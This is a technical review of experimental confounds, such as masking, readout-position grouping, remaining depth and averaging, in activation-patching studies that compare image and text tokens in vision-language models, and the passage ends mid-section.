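# Confounds in comparing activation patching on image tokens and text tokens in vision-language models

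## How activation patching works in a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and some text and writes text in reply. Most current ones consist of a language model and a front end that turns the picture into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Activation patching tests which of the network's internal states an answer depends on. A researcher runs the model on one input and saves some of the states, then runs it on a second input, overwriting the matching states with the saved copies, and measures how much the output changes.

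The method comes from work on text-only language models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing how the input was corrupted or how the output was measured could change which components looked important. In vision-language models, researchers have used patching to test whether an answer depends more on image-token or text-token positions, and have reached opposite conclusions. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, changed most answers by patching image tokens and hardly any by patching text tokens. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, found that patching text tokens had a far larger effect than patching image tokens in another model, PaliGemma. The two groups copied different states into different layers and measured the outcome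 on different scales, so the disagreement may come from the experiments rather than the models.

### From a picture to a row of tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and begins by looking up a vector for every token. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the model LLaVA, extended this scheme to images with a design that most later models have kept. An image encoder, a network already trained on images, divides the image into square patches and returns one vector per patch. A trained matrix then converts each patch vector to the length of a word vector. In the successor model LLaVA-1.5, an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes a grid of 24 by 24 patches, which gives 576 vectors (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The patch vectors and word vectors form one sequence, which is processed by a single decoder, the stack of layers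 that generates text. In this section, image tokens are the positions in that sequence that hold encoded patches, and text tokens are the positions that hold the words of the prompt.

The number of image tokens varies widely between models. PaliGemma uses 256, 1,024 or 4,096, depending on the image resolution (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024, *PaliGemma*). The seven models in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) range from a median of 70 in Qwen3.5-9B, which merges neighboring patches, to 576 in LLaVA-1.5. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five permitted maximums between 70 and 1,120. A short question adds perhaps a dozen or two text tokens, so image positions may outnumber text positions thirty to one in one study and four to one in another.

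Some vision-language models bring in the image through cross-attention layers instead of placing image patches in the token sequence. Llama-3.2-Vision, one of five models examined in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), works this way. Such a model has no image positions in its sequence, so the comparison between patching image tokens and patching text tokens does not apply to it in the same form.

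Inside the decoder, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. It begins as the word or patch vector, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. A layer has two parts. One, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions. Each of its units, or heads, adds to position *i* a weighted sum over other positions:

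output at *i* = Σ over *j* of A(*i*, *j*) · W · x(*j*)

Here x(*j*) is the head's input vector at position *j*, and W is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The weights A(*i*, *j*) determine which positions it copies from and add up to one for each *i*.

After the first few layers, a position's state is no longer purely "image" or purely "text". By the middle of the decoder, attention may have moved a good deal of information about a banana from the image positions into the vector at the word "color". Patching that vector replaces everything that has accumulated there, including what came from the picture.

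### Which positions can draw on which

The attention mask determines which attention weights can be nonzero. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the image precedes the question, the states at the image positions are therefore the same at every layer, regardless of the question.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rest of the prompt changes the image states in Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared these states with those from the image shown alone, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image, and they attribute the remaining gap to the system message, a fixed instruction at the start of the prompt. When the question came before the image, the similarity fell to 0.86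 on average and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

The causal mask also gives image tokens unequal access to one another. The decoder takes patches in reading order, so the first patch can attend to no other patch, while the last can attend to all of them (*From Drop-off to Recovery*, 2026). Gemma 3 removes this inequality. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its attention is bidirectional within an image and causal everywhere else, so image tokens still cannot attend to a question placed after the image.

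PaliGemma uses a prefix mask. Beyer and colleagues put the image tokens first, followed by a start-of-text token, the prompt and a separator, and let all these positions attend to each other so that the image tokens could adjust to the task. Only the generated answer is causally masked. The image states therefore depend on the question, and a patch at the text positions can alter the image positions in later layers, which cannot happen in a causal model with the image first. The two studies with opposite findings therefore also differ in masking, since Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched causal decoders.

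Under either mask, the model computes the first token of its answer from the final state at the last position of the prompt, called the readout position. In a causal model, this is the only prompt position that can draw on the whole prompt. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) treats it as its own group, separate from the data and question positions. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model has learned about the world, patches only this position.

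Information from the image can reach the readout position directly or through the words in between. Abhinandan and colleagues tested the direct route by setting the readout position's attention to the image to zero in all 36 layers. When the question came after the image, this did not change accuracy, but cutting attention to the question lowered it by 5.6 percentage points. When the question came first, cutting attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, and cutting attention to the question had no measurable effect. The model answered only about 59 percent of these yes-or-no questions correctly before any cuts, so the test could have missed a small direct contribution. Still, the results are consistent with the information needed for the answer passing from the image through the question's words to the readout position in the common image-first order.

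### One experiment with two bananas

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used pairs of images from a dataset. In each pair, one image shows an object as usual and the other shows it with a feature altered, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. The edited image is a counterfactual image, which looks natural but differs from the original in the feature that decides the answer. The numbers in the following description of the experiment are invented for illustration.

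The researcher first shows the model the yellow banana and asks for its color. This is the donor run. At some chosen layer, say the tenth, she saves the residual stream at every position. She then shows the model the blue banana with the same question, which is the recipient run, and records the answer without any interference. Finally she repeats the recipient run up to layer 10, overwrites the states at a chosen set of positions with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers run normally. Bhutani and colleagues write the operation compactly. If S is the set of patched positions, the state at position *i* becomes

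- the donor's state, if *i* belongs to S;
- the recipient's own state, if it does not.

S contains all the image positions in an image patch and all the text positions in a text patch. The two images must produce the same number of tokens, or some saved states would have no counterpart.

The model assigns every possible next token a raw score, or logit. Suppose that in the blue-banana run "yellow" scores 4 below "blue", and in the yellow-banana run 6 above it. The gap between the two runs, before any patching, is 10. This is the total effect. Suppose also that the image patch raises the score of "yellow" from 4 below "blue" to 3 above it, a change of 7, and that the text patch raises it only to 3 below, a change of 1. Dividing by the total effect gives restoration scores of 0.7 and 0.1. In general,

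restoration score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the output measure in the run of that name. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 that it brought back the full difference. The clean run is the one on the original input, here the yellow banana, and the corrupted run is the one on the altered input, here the blue. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), an influential early use of the method on text, defined the total effect in the same way but with probabilities, and made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the word vectors. Liu and colleagues carried that recipe over to images, with noise on all image tokens and the difference between two logits as the measure. Noise and a blue banana are two kinds of corruption baseline, that is, two choices of what replaces the original.

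The example uses denoising, in which the researcher pastes clean states into a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the original answer. In noising, the researcher pastes blue-banana states into the yellow-banana run to test whether the clean states were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two methods are not symmetric. If two sets of positions each hold enough color information to determine the answer, restoring either set brings "yellow" back, but corrupting only one leaves "yellow" in place because the other set is intact. A stream may therefore look important under denoising and unnecessary under noising, even though the model hasn't changed.

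Studies of the two streams report their effects in several units:

- Logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, such as "yellow" minus "blue".
- Probability is the share that the model gives to one answer after converting all logits into numbers that add up to one.
- KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution over the whole vocabulary lies from another; it is zero when they agree and has no upper limit.
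- The share of answers flipped is the fraction of examples in which the patch turns the recipient's answer into the donor's.

In the example, the image patch flips the answer and the text patch does not. Counting flips therefore gives 1 for the image patch and 0 for the text patch, while their restoration scores were 0.7 and 0.1. The choice of measure alone can widen or narrow the gap between image and text patches.

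### Facts about the model and products of the design

Here, a stream is all the token positions of one kind, image or text, followed through the layers. A stream asymmetry is a difference between the measured effects of patching the image stream and patching the text stream. This difference can come from the model or from the design of the experiment. A confound is any feature of the design that differs between the two patches, or affects them differently, and could by itself create, enlarge or hide the asymmetry.

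The choice of which input to change can completely determine the result of a patching comparison. In a hypothetical case, two researchers study the same causal model, with the image placed before the question, and both patch the vectors that enter the first layer. The first keeps the question "What color is this?" and changes the image from a yellow banana to a blue one. Only the image vectors entering that layer differ between her two runs, so her image patch scores exactly 1 and her text patch exactly 0. The second keeps the blue banana and changes the question from "What color is this?" to "What fruit is this?". Only the text vectors differ between his runs, so his text patch scores 1 and his image patch scores 0. His image patch would also score 0 at every later layer, because the mask prevents image positions from receiving information from the question. The first researcher concludes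 that the model relies on its image tokens, and the second concludes that it relies on its text tokens, but they would have gotten the same scores from any causal model that answers both questions.

Real experiments are rarely so clear-cut, but their results can also depend on the design. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tasks on which pasted text states could not override a competing picture but contained enough information to recover the answer when random noise replaced that picture.

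Researchers also have to choose how to sort positions into image and text groups. Bhutani and colleagues count everything after the image as text: the question, the answer options and the cue to answer. Their text group therefore includes the readout position, whose state the model uses to compute its answer, and anything before the image is in neither group. Under the same rule, PaliGemma's start-of-text token would also count as text, because it comes after the image. A text patch may therefore replace only the words of a question, or those words along with template markers, the start token and the readout state.

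## Experiments that overwrite late layers with early or average states

Shanbhag and colleagues gave the donor and recipient runs the same picture and question, whereas the banana experiment used different pictures. They saved the states that PaliGemma-3B computed in its early layers and pasted them into its late layers at the same positions. The experiment can show how much the output depends on what the skipped layers compute at those positions, but not which positions hold the information that decides an answer, because the input never varies.

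### Early states in late layers

The images came from PixelProse, a collection of captioned pictures, and the question was always "How many objects are in the image?" PaliGemma-3B turns each picture into 1,024 tokens, and its decoder has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17. Shanbhag and colleagues saved the states from layers 2–4 and pasted them into layers 15–17, once at the image positions (indices 1 to 1024) and once at the text positions (1025 and up). They measured the KL divergence between the output distributions of the unpatched and patched runs. They repeated the experiment on two other models, pasting layers 2–4 into the last three layers.

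| Model | Layers overwritten | Mean KL, image patch | Mean KL, text patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 15–17 | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 25–27 | 0.0094 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 39–41 | 0.28 | 40.89 |

In every model, the KL for the text patch is more than a hundred times the KL for the image patch. The experiments on the two additional models also varied the source layers and recorded the logit of the correct answer. Without a patch, this logit averaged about 15.8 in Qwen2-VL-2B and 12.8 in PaliGemma2-10B.

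| Model | Source layers | Change in answer logit, image patch | Change in answer logit, text patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 2–4 | +0.65 | −13.76 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 5–7 | −0.29 | −13.97 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 7–9 | −0.39 | −14.77 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 10–12 | −0.28 | −13.50 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 2–6 | +3.51 | −16.70 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 18–22 | +3.59 | −0.21 |

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image and text tokens develop differently. They argue that image tokens leave the image encoder already rich in meaning and barely change in the decoder, so an early state can replace a late one. Text tokens start as bare words and need the full depth of the network. They infer that the model processes the text first and retrieves visual information near the end. In an earlier version of the paper, they also named this bias toward processing text first as a main reason why learned language habits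 can override what a picture shows.

Their other measurements partly fit this reading. In PaliGemma-3B, the cosine similarity between an image token's states in neighboring layers stays high through layer 10 and then declines, reaching about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. At layer 7, the average update to text tokens jumps while the update to image tokens stays flat. However, a layer's update changes the direction of an already large vector only slightly, so high similarity does not prove that the layer did nothing useful.

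### The readout position inside the text group

The text group runs from index 1025 to the end of the sequence, so it includes the readout position. Shanbhag and colleagues do not specify whether they overwrote the input or the output of each layer, or which source layer went to which target. The simplest case is that they overwrote outputs and kept the order, so that layer 2 went to layer 15, layer 3 to layer 16 and layer 4 to layer 17. The text patch then affects the readout position as follows:

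1. Layers 0 to 15 run normally, and the readout position gathers information from the picture and the question.
2. The patch replaces its state after layer 15 with the state from layer 2. Layer 16 runs on that state, and the patch then replaces the result with the state from layer 3.
3. Layer 17 runs, and the patch replaces the result with the state from layer 4. No layers remain, so the model converts this vector directly into logits.

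The output therefore depends on a single vector, the state of the readout position after layer 4. The states pasted at the other text positions have no effect because nothing uses them after the final replacement. Patching only the readout position would have given the same KL of 34.23.

The image patch has a much weaker route to the output. Image states pasted after layer 15 can affect the readout position through attention in layer 16, and those pasted after layer 16 can affect it through attention in layer 17. States pasted after layer 17 have no effect because no attention layers remain. The readout position also keeps all the information it received in layers 0 to 15, including what came from the unaltered picture.

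This design has two confounds. First, only the text group includes the position from which the answer is read (the readout-position confound). Second, an image patch can affect the answer only through later attention layers, so a patch near the top of the network has little chance to change it (the remaining-depth confound).

If the patches overwrote layer inputs instead, the imbalance would shrink but remain. The image patch could act through attention in layers 15, 16 and 17. After the text patch, the readout position would have only one normal layer, the last, to make up for the thirteen layers it had skipped.

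### Early states at the output head

Sending an intermediate state straight to the output head, the final step that turns a vector into logits, is a known technique called the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

logits = LayerNorm(h) · W

where h is the state after some layer, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the matrix that assigns a logit to every word in the vocabulary. They also describe a variant that keeps the last layer:

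logits = LayerNorm(h + F(h)) · W

Here F(h) is what the last layer adds. The original formula corresponds to overwriting layer outputs at the readout position, and the variant corresponds to overwriting layer inputs.

Early states usually decode badly this way. Belrose and colleagues found that in two text-only models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible next word in more than half of the layers. They attribute part of the problem to drift, meaning that the network represents features differently at different depths, often with a sharp change at the final layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes it as well established that the logit lens fails on early layers.

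The problem may be worse in PaliGemma, whose Gemma decoder uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to produce output logits. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares versions of the text-only model OLMo-1B with and without this sharing. In that comparison, a trained map first translated the states for the output head, a step that pasted states don't get. Even so, predictions at the input layer differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits in the shared version and 7.0 bits in the other.

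These models process no images, so we should expect a large effect from pasting early states at the readout position in language models in general. The effect is not evidence of a special dependence on text over images.

### What the published numbers support

The sizes of the text effects are consistent with this explanation. Qwen2-VL has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so if the KL values use natural logarithms, as is common, a uniform prediction would have a KL of at most 11.9 from the clean distribution. The measured mean is close to this maximum at 11.36, with a standard deviation of only 0.30 across images. The patched model's prediction was therefore probably almost uniform regardless of the image.

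The loss that Shanbhag and colleagues report for the same patch supports the same conclusion. It falls from 19.57 to 12.09, which looks like an improvement, even though the correct answer's logit collapses. A loss of 19.57 means the model gave the scored token a probability of about three in a billion, so that token cannot have been an answer the model was confident in. A uniform guess over all tokens would raise that probability and bring the loss to about 11.9.

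PaliGemma-3B's KL of 34.23 is too high to come from a uniform output distribution, which could produce a KL of at most 12.5 with its vocabulary of about 257,000 tokens. Its patched output must instead have given extremely low probability to tokens that the clean run favored. Differences in text KL between the models may therefore reflect how their output heads handle an early state more than how much the models rely on text.

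In Qwen2-VL-2B, overwriting late text-token states with states from layers 10–12 causes a drop of 13.50 logits, almost the same as the 13.76 drop with states from layers 2–4. If text-token states improved steadily with depth, those from layers 10–12 should do noticeably less damage. The similar drops are easier to explain if the answer becomes readable at the last position only in much later layers.

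Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, applied the logit lens at every layer of two related models and measured how far the correct answer scored above the strongest alternative. This margin peaked at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B and at layer 14 of 18 in PaliGemma-3B. If the smaller Qwen model behaves similarly, all four of its source ranges are well before the peak.

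The remaining-depth confound is clearest when Shanbhag and colleagues paste the early image states of PaliGemma-3B into the middle layers. The mean KL is 0.89, compared with 0.20 when the target is the last three layers. They infer that the image representations stay unaltered, because the output is stable again when the target is late. But the middle layers are closer to the source, so if KL measured how much the image states had changed between source and target, it should normally be smaller there. It is more than four times as large, as one would expect if the effect grew with the number of later layers that can use the pasted states. The middle layers may also be where the model uses the image most, so this result does not show how much of the increase comes from depth alone.

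The result from layers 18–22 of PaliGemma2-10B is harder to explain, because pasting these text states into the end of the 42-layer decoder lowers the correct answer's logit by only 0.21. This contradicts the claim that text needs the whole network, since states from about halfway through work nearly as well as late ones by this measure. The readout explanation also requires the last position to contain a readable answer by about layer 22, but Mann and colleagues found the peak much later, relative to depth, in the smaller PaliGemma. The larger model may reach its answer earlier, and applying the logit lens to layers 18–22 would test this.

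A single logit may also mislead. The logit of "2" can stay near 12.6 while a rival overtakes it, and Shanbhag and colleagues give no KL for this source range. In PaliGemma2-10B, the image patches raise the answer logit by about 3.5, but they may raise many other logits by a similar amount, which would leave the probabilities almost the same. Shanbhag and colleagues suggest that early image states may give the output head a better visual signal. However, no image position feeds the output head when the model predicts the next token, so the change must pass through attention.

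Several details of the experiments are unclear:

- In PaliGemma2-10B, the source ranges for the logit tests contain five layers (2–6 and 18–22), while the target contains four (38–41). At least one source layer must go unused, and which one matters because the last pasted state may determine the output.
- The KL test on PaliGemma2-10B pastes layers 2–4 into layers 39–41, so its results do not come from the same intervention as the logit results.
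- For Qwen2-VL-2B, the discussion describes moving states within the "vision tower", a term for the image encoder, although the methods place every patch in the decoder. If the image patches were in the encoder, the image and text rows for that model describe interventions on different networks.
- Depending on whether the indices begin at zero or one, PaliGemma's start-of-text token, which follows the image, belongs to the image group or the text group. The choice could matter because start tokens often develop a massive activation that an early state would lack.

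Another plot conflicts with the main numbers. Its caption gives a mean KL of 0.06 when image states go into layers 0–8 of PaliGemma-3B and 0.01 when they go into layers 9–17. The later range includes layers 15–17, where the main experiment found 0.20, and probably some of the middle layers that produced 0.89. A twentyfold reduction would be surprising, even though overwriting more layers need not always increase the effect. The caption also gives a "natural baseline" variation of 0.07, although two identical runs of a deterministic model should not differ. Shanbhag and colleagues do not identify the source layers for this plot. The effect is larger in the early layers, as expected if it depends on how many layers remain after the patch, but the values are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

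### Freezing tokens in place

*ShortV* (2025) provides clearer evidence about depth. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues wanted to find layers that could skip image tokens to save computation. They froze either the image tokens or the text tokens in one layer of LLaVA-1.5 at a time. A frozen token leaves the layer in the same state it entered, but the other tokens can still read it. The team measured the KL divergence from the normal output on 2,000 captioning and question-answering examples.

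Every layer had a lower score for image tokens than for text tokens. Yuan and colleagues point out that the last layer's score for image tokens is always zero, because its changes to those tokens cannot affect the output. For the 7B model, they selected the 19 of 32 layers with the lowest image scores, which were layers 0, 2, 3, 12 and 17 through 31.

Remaining depth can help explain the low scores in the upper half of the network, where few or no later layers can read an updated image token. It cannot explain the low scores of layers 0, 2 and 3, since almost the whole network comes after them. In those layers, the model seems to need little further processing of image tokens. This partly supports Shanbhag and colleagues' claim that image tokens arrive in a usable form, even though their patching results exaggerate the difference from text.

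Yuan and colleagues also froze tokens in 19 layers at once and tested the model on GQA, a set of questions about images. Accuracy was 61.9 percent with no tokens frozen, 60.9 percent with the image tokens frozen, and 2.9 percent with the text tokens frozen. When they froze a random selection of tokens, equal in number to the image tokens, accuracy fell to 2.3 percent.

Most of those random tokens must have been image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, and Yuan and colleagues assume 64 text tokens when they estimate computing costs. A random draw of 576 of these 640 positions would include about nine-tenths of each kind, or 518 image tokens and 58 text tokens, and it would include the readout position nine times out of ten. Because the draw froze most of the text tokens too, the collapse adds little to the result for freezing the text tokens. It also does not show whether the damage came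 from freezing the readout position or the words of the question, since the draw usually included both. Yuan and colleagues also chose the layers to freeze separately for image tokens, text tokens and all tokens together, so the frozen layers differed between conditions.

### Average states in place of real ones

In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) removed information by averaging it. They ran each model on 100 training examples and calculated separate averages for the image and text streams at every layer. They averaged each stream over all its positions within an example, then across examples, so that long prompts and large images would not dominate.

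During the test, these averages replaced the outputs of seven linear maps in each patched layer. Four belong to attention. The query and key maps determine the attention weights, the value map supplies the content that attention moves, and the output map writes the result to the residual stream. The other three belong to the MLP. The patch leaves the residual stream itself in place, so each position keeps the vector it brought into the layer and receives an average update.

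Chowdhury and colleagues patched the image stream, the text stream or both. They added layers one at a time, either from layer 0 toward the output (a forward sweep) or from the last layer toward the input (a backward sweep), and measured accuracy on 100 validation questions at every step. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-NeXT on questions about which objects a picture contains, where objects are relative to each other, and school science.

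Accuracy changed little when the image averages covered many early or late layers, but it fell much more when the patch extended into the middle of the network. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the sensitive region was roughly layers 14 to 21 of 36. The paper describes averaging the text stream as "broadly damaging" and concludes that the redundancy lies mainly in the visual computation.

Larger tests support the result for images. Chowdhury and colleagues used the sweeps to choose layers where the model could skip its usual processing of image tokens. With a tolerance of 3 percent on the validation questions, average accuracy on the full test sets fell from 64.1 to 60.1 percent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 69.3 to 65.7 percent in the 13B model. They ran no equivalent test for text, so the evidence for text comes only from the 100-question sweeps.

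Patching image tokens in the last layer can affect the output more here than in the experiment with early states, because averaging the keys and values at image positions changes what the readout position receives from the image in that same layer. When the values are identical, attention collects the same content from every image patch. The small loss of accuracy in the late layers is therefore good evidence that the model no longer depends on details from individual patches by that stage, though the comparison with text is much less certain.

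### What an average removes from each stream

The output of one of these maps at position *t* can be written as

a(*t*) = μ + d(*t*)

where μ is the average for the stream and d(*t*) is the difference at that position. Replacing a(*t*) with μ removes d(*t*). The average therefore does little harm if all positions have similar outputs, and a lot of harm if one position does something unusual and important.

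Suppose a map's output along some direction pushes the answer toward "yes", and a patch replaces each position's value along that direction with the average for its stream, image or text. In an invented example, 576 image positions have values between 0.9 and 1.1 with an average of 1, so none changes by more than 0.1. Of the 20 text positions, the readout position has a value of 5 and the others have a value of 0, so the text average is 0.25. The same averaging therefore removes 95 percent of the readout position's push toward "yes".

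Text positions are likely to be more varied than image patches, since they may include question words, punctuation, answer options, chat template markers and the readout position. If the group also includes the start token, averaging may remove that token's massive activation. The readout position is particularly vulnerable to averaging because it often holds a template marker that is the same in every prompt. Information that distinguishes one question from another can reach that position only through attention, and the average blocks that information in a patched layer.

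This problem appears at the first step of the backward sweep. Averaging text in the last layer replaces the readout position's final update with the average of the updates at all text positions, whereas averaging the image stream leaves the readout position's MLP untouched and changes only what attention can collect from the image. The joint sweep also averages the readout position, so comparing it with the image-only sweep does not isolate the role of the question's words.

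Chowdhury and colleagues tested other replacements for the image stream in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Averages generally preserved accuracy best. Zeros and random noise caused larger early losses, especially on the science questions, while the output from a randomly chosen real image token was competitive in some layers. This suggests that image positions are partly interchangeable there. They did not run the same comparison for text. They set the noise strength from the spread of the image outputs. Measuring the same spread for text, with and without the readout position, would show how much more information the text average removes.

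### Separating the readout position

Researchers can patch the readout position as a third group, alongside the image tokens and the remaining text tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* does this with pairs of images, leaves out special tokens, and patches every group at the same layer. In those experiments, which stream has the larger effect depends on the task and the prompt.

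In this arrangement, the image tokens and the remaining text tokens can affect the output only through attention in later layers. Both groups have the same number of layers left, and replacing either group's outputs at the last layer has no effect. Any difference between the groups at an earlier layer can no longer come from one group having direct access to the output head.

Patching only the readout position would directly test the early-state result. If the experiment overwrote layer outputs, this patch should reproduce the full text KL of 34.23, and patching the other text positions should have only a limited effect, through attention. A large effect from those other positions would be better evidence that words need more processing than image patches. The test should cover target layers in the middle of the network as well as at the end, because image positions and the other text positions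 have little chance to affect the output in the last few layers.

Patches to image and text tokens can take different routes to the readout position even when the same number of layers remain. Information from the image may pass first to a word and then to the readout position, which takes two attention layers, while a patch at the word needs only one. In PaliGemma, the words can also influence the image positions. Measuring the effect at every layer would reveal these delays, but measuring it at a single late layer may miss them.

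The averaging experiment needs a similar change. A text-only sweep could leave the readout position unchanged, and a separate sweep could replace the readout position's outputs with their average at that position across examples. This replacement would keep the position's usual behavior and remove only what is specific to the current image and question.

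## Experiments that swap states between two matched images

When the donor run uses a different picture, as in the banana example, a patch can transfer a particular answer to the recipient run, and researchers can count how often it does. Patching in early or average states can only disrupt the recipient run's answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues counted these transfers in nine models and found roughly the reverse of the PaliGemma result.

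### Color swaps in nine models

The pictures came from Visual-Counterfact, a dataset of everyday objects with an altered color or size. For each model, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 100 color pairs, with the altered object in the recipient run and the ordinary one in the donor run. They copied the donor's states into the recipient run at a single layer and counted a flip when the answer changed to the object's usual color.

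They chose the layer to patch with the logit lens, comparing the logits of the two colors at the last position in every layer. The crossover is the first layer at which the altered color's logit becomes consistently higher. The published case studies give the patched layer for three models: layer 12 in LLaVA-v1.5, layer 18 in Qwen2-VL and layer 19 in InternVL2. Each is about two layers before the model's average crossover.

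| Model | Average crossover (% of depth) | Flips, all positions | Flips, image positions | Flips, text positions | Image flips as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36 | 82 | 83 | 0 | 101% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37 | 72 | 72 | 2 | 100% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40 | 60 | 58 | 0 | 97% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 42 | 78 | 77 | 1 | 99% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 52 | 73 | 73 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57 | 84 | 84 | 0 | 100% |
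| LLaVA-OneVision | 60 | 68 | 67 | 0 | 99% |
| InternVL2-8B | 66 | 63 | 51 | 1 | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71 | 82 | 57 | 0 | 70% |

Patching only the last position flipped 0 to 1 percent of answers.

Patching all positions gives each one the donor's state, so the remaining layers repeat the donor run and the first token of the answer must be the donor's. The 60 to 84 flips therefore count the pairs in which the model named the altered color for one picture and the usual color for the other. They are a good total effect to compare the partial patches with, but they are not evidence that the chosen layers drive the decision, because they would be the same at any other layer.

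Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found no reverse flips, from the usual color to the altered one, in 900 samples. They take this as confirmation that the influence runs in one direction. But the image in the donor run showed a yellow banana, so there was no reason to expect states from that run to produce "blue".

### What a text patch can carry

Both runs ask the same question, so every word starts with the same vector in each. Let t(*ℓ*) be the state of one question word after layer *ℓ*. The text patch changes that state by

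D(*ℓ*) = t(*ℓ*) with the yellow banana − t(*ℓ*) with the blue banana

Before the first layer, D is zero. Any later difference must come from the image positions through attention, either directly or through another text token. Information that the state contains in both runs, such as the fact that the question asks for a color, cancels out. A text patch in this design can therefore transfer only information that the text positions have received from the image.

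The color experiment therefore reverses the result from Shanbhag and colleagues without contradicting it. Their early states also removed the shared content at the readout position, so their result shows that the output needs a well-processed state there. The color experiment shows that, at one layer, the text states held too little information about the picture's color to override the image states. A model could depend completely on the words of the question and still score 0 for text in the color experiment, because those words never changed.

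The readout position also matters much less here. Patching it alone flips at most 1 percent of answers, so including it in the text group cannot hide or create a large text effect.

### One layer per model

In Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, positions outside the image must hold some color information, although not enough to flip an answer while the image positions still hold the other color. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL-7B, patching all positions flips 82 answers and patching only the image positions flips 57, so at least 25 answers flip in the first case but not in the second. For InternVL2-8B the number is at least 12. These results count against their conclusion that text tokens "do not provide any causal information" about which color the model chooses. They themselves suggest that Qwen2-VL moves some visual information into text positions.

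The two exceptions are also the models with the deepest crossovers. In the seven models whose average crossover is at 60 percent of depth or earlier, the image patch keeps 97 to 101 percent of the full effect. It keeps 81 percent in the model with a crossover at 66 percent of depth, and 70 percent in the model with a crossover at 71 percent. The simplest explanation is that the researchers patched these two models at later layers, after more of the color information had moved out of the image positions. This assumes that the patched layers follow the crossovers, as they do in the three case studies.

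The same pattern complicates their claim that scaling removes the differences between architectures, which they infer from all three larger models retaining the full effect. The crossover comes at 37 percent of depth in InternVL2-26B versus 66 percent in the 8B model, and at 57 percent in Qwen2-VL-72B versus 71 percent in the 7B model. The larger models may therefore retain more of the effect because they were patched relatively earlier. Patching the small and large versions at several matched depths would separate the two explanations.

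The result for the last position also depends on the layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that last-token patching, a common method in text-only models, fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many positions. But the model computes its first answer token from the last position alone, so patching that position after the final layer would make the recipient give the donor's answer every time. Somewhere above the layer they tested, the flip rate must therefore rise from near 0 to the rate for patching all positions.

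*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* suggests where this happens. The study used the same collection of recolored objects but kept the picture fixed and changed the question, from the color of "this strawberry" to the color a strawberry usually has. It patched only the last position. In each of five models, the shortest run of layers that accounted for 80 percent of the rise in restoration began at 52 to 76 percent of depth and was 7 to 16 layers long. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which appears in both studies, has its average color crossover at 40 percent of depth, before any of these runs begin. The depths need not match exactly, because this study contrasts questions rather than pictures, but last-position patching clearly works in these models when it is done at late enough layers.

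In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold in Qwen3-VL-8B. They patched the state at the colon just before the model's answer. With patches up to layer 20, the model still gave the recipient's original answer in at least 99.6 percent of cases. From layer 30 on, it gave the donor's answer in at least 95 percent.

### Image and text effects at different depths

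Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, measured both kinds of patch at several depths in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Their pictures show a grid of cards, each describing an item, and the model must choose a set of items that satisfies several rules. They corrupted each picture by giving one wrong item a low cost and the required color, which made it look attractive but left the correct choice unchanged. They kept pairs in which the model chose correctly from the clean picture and wrongly from the corrupted one, then pasted clean states into the corrupted run.

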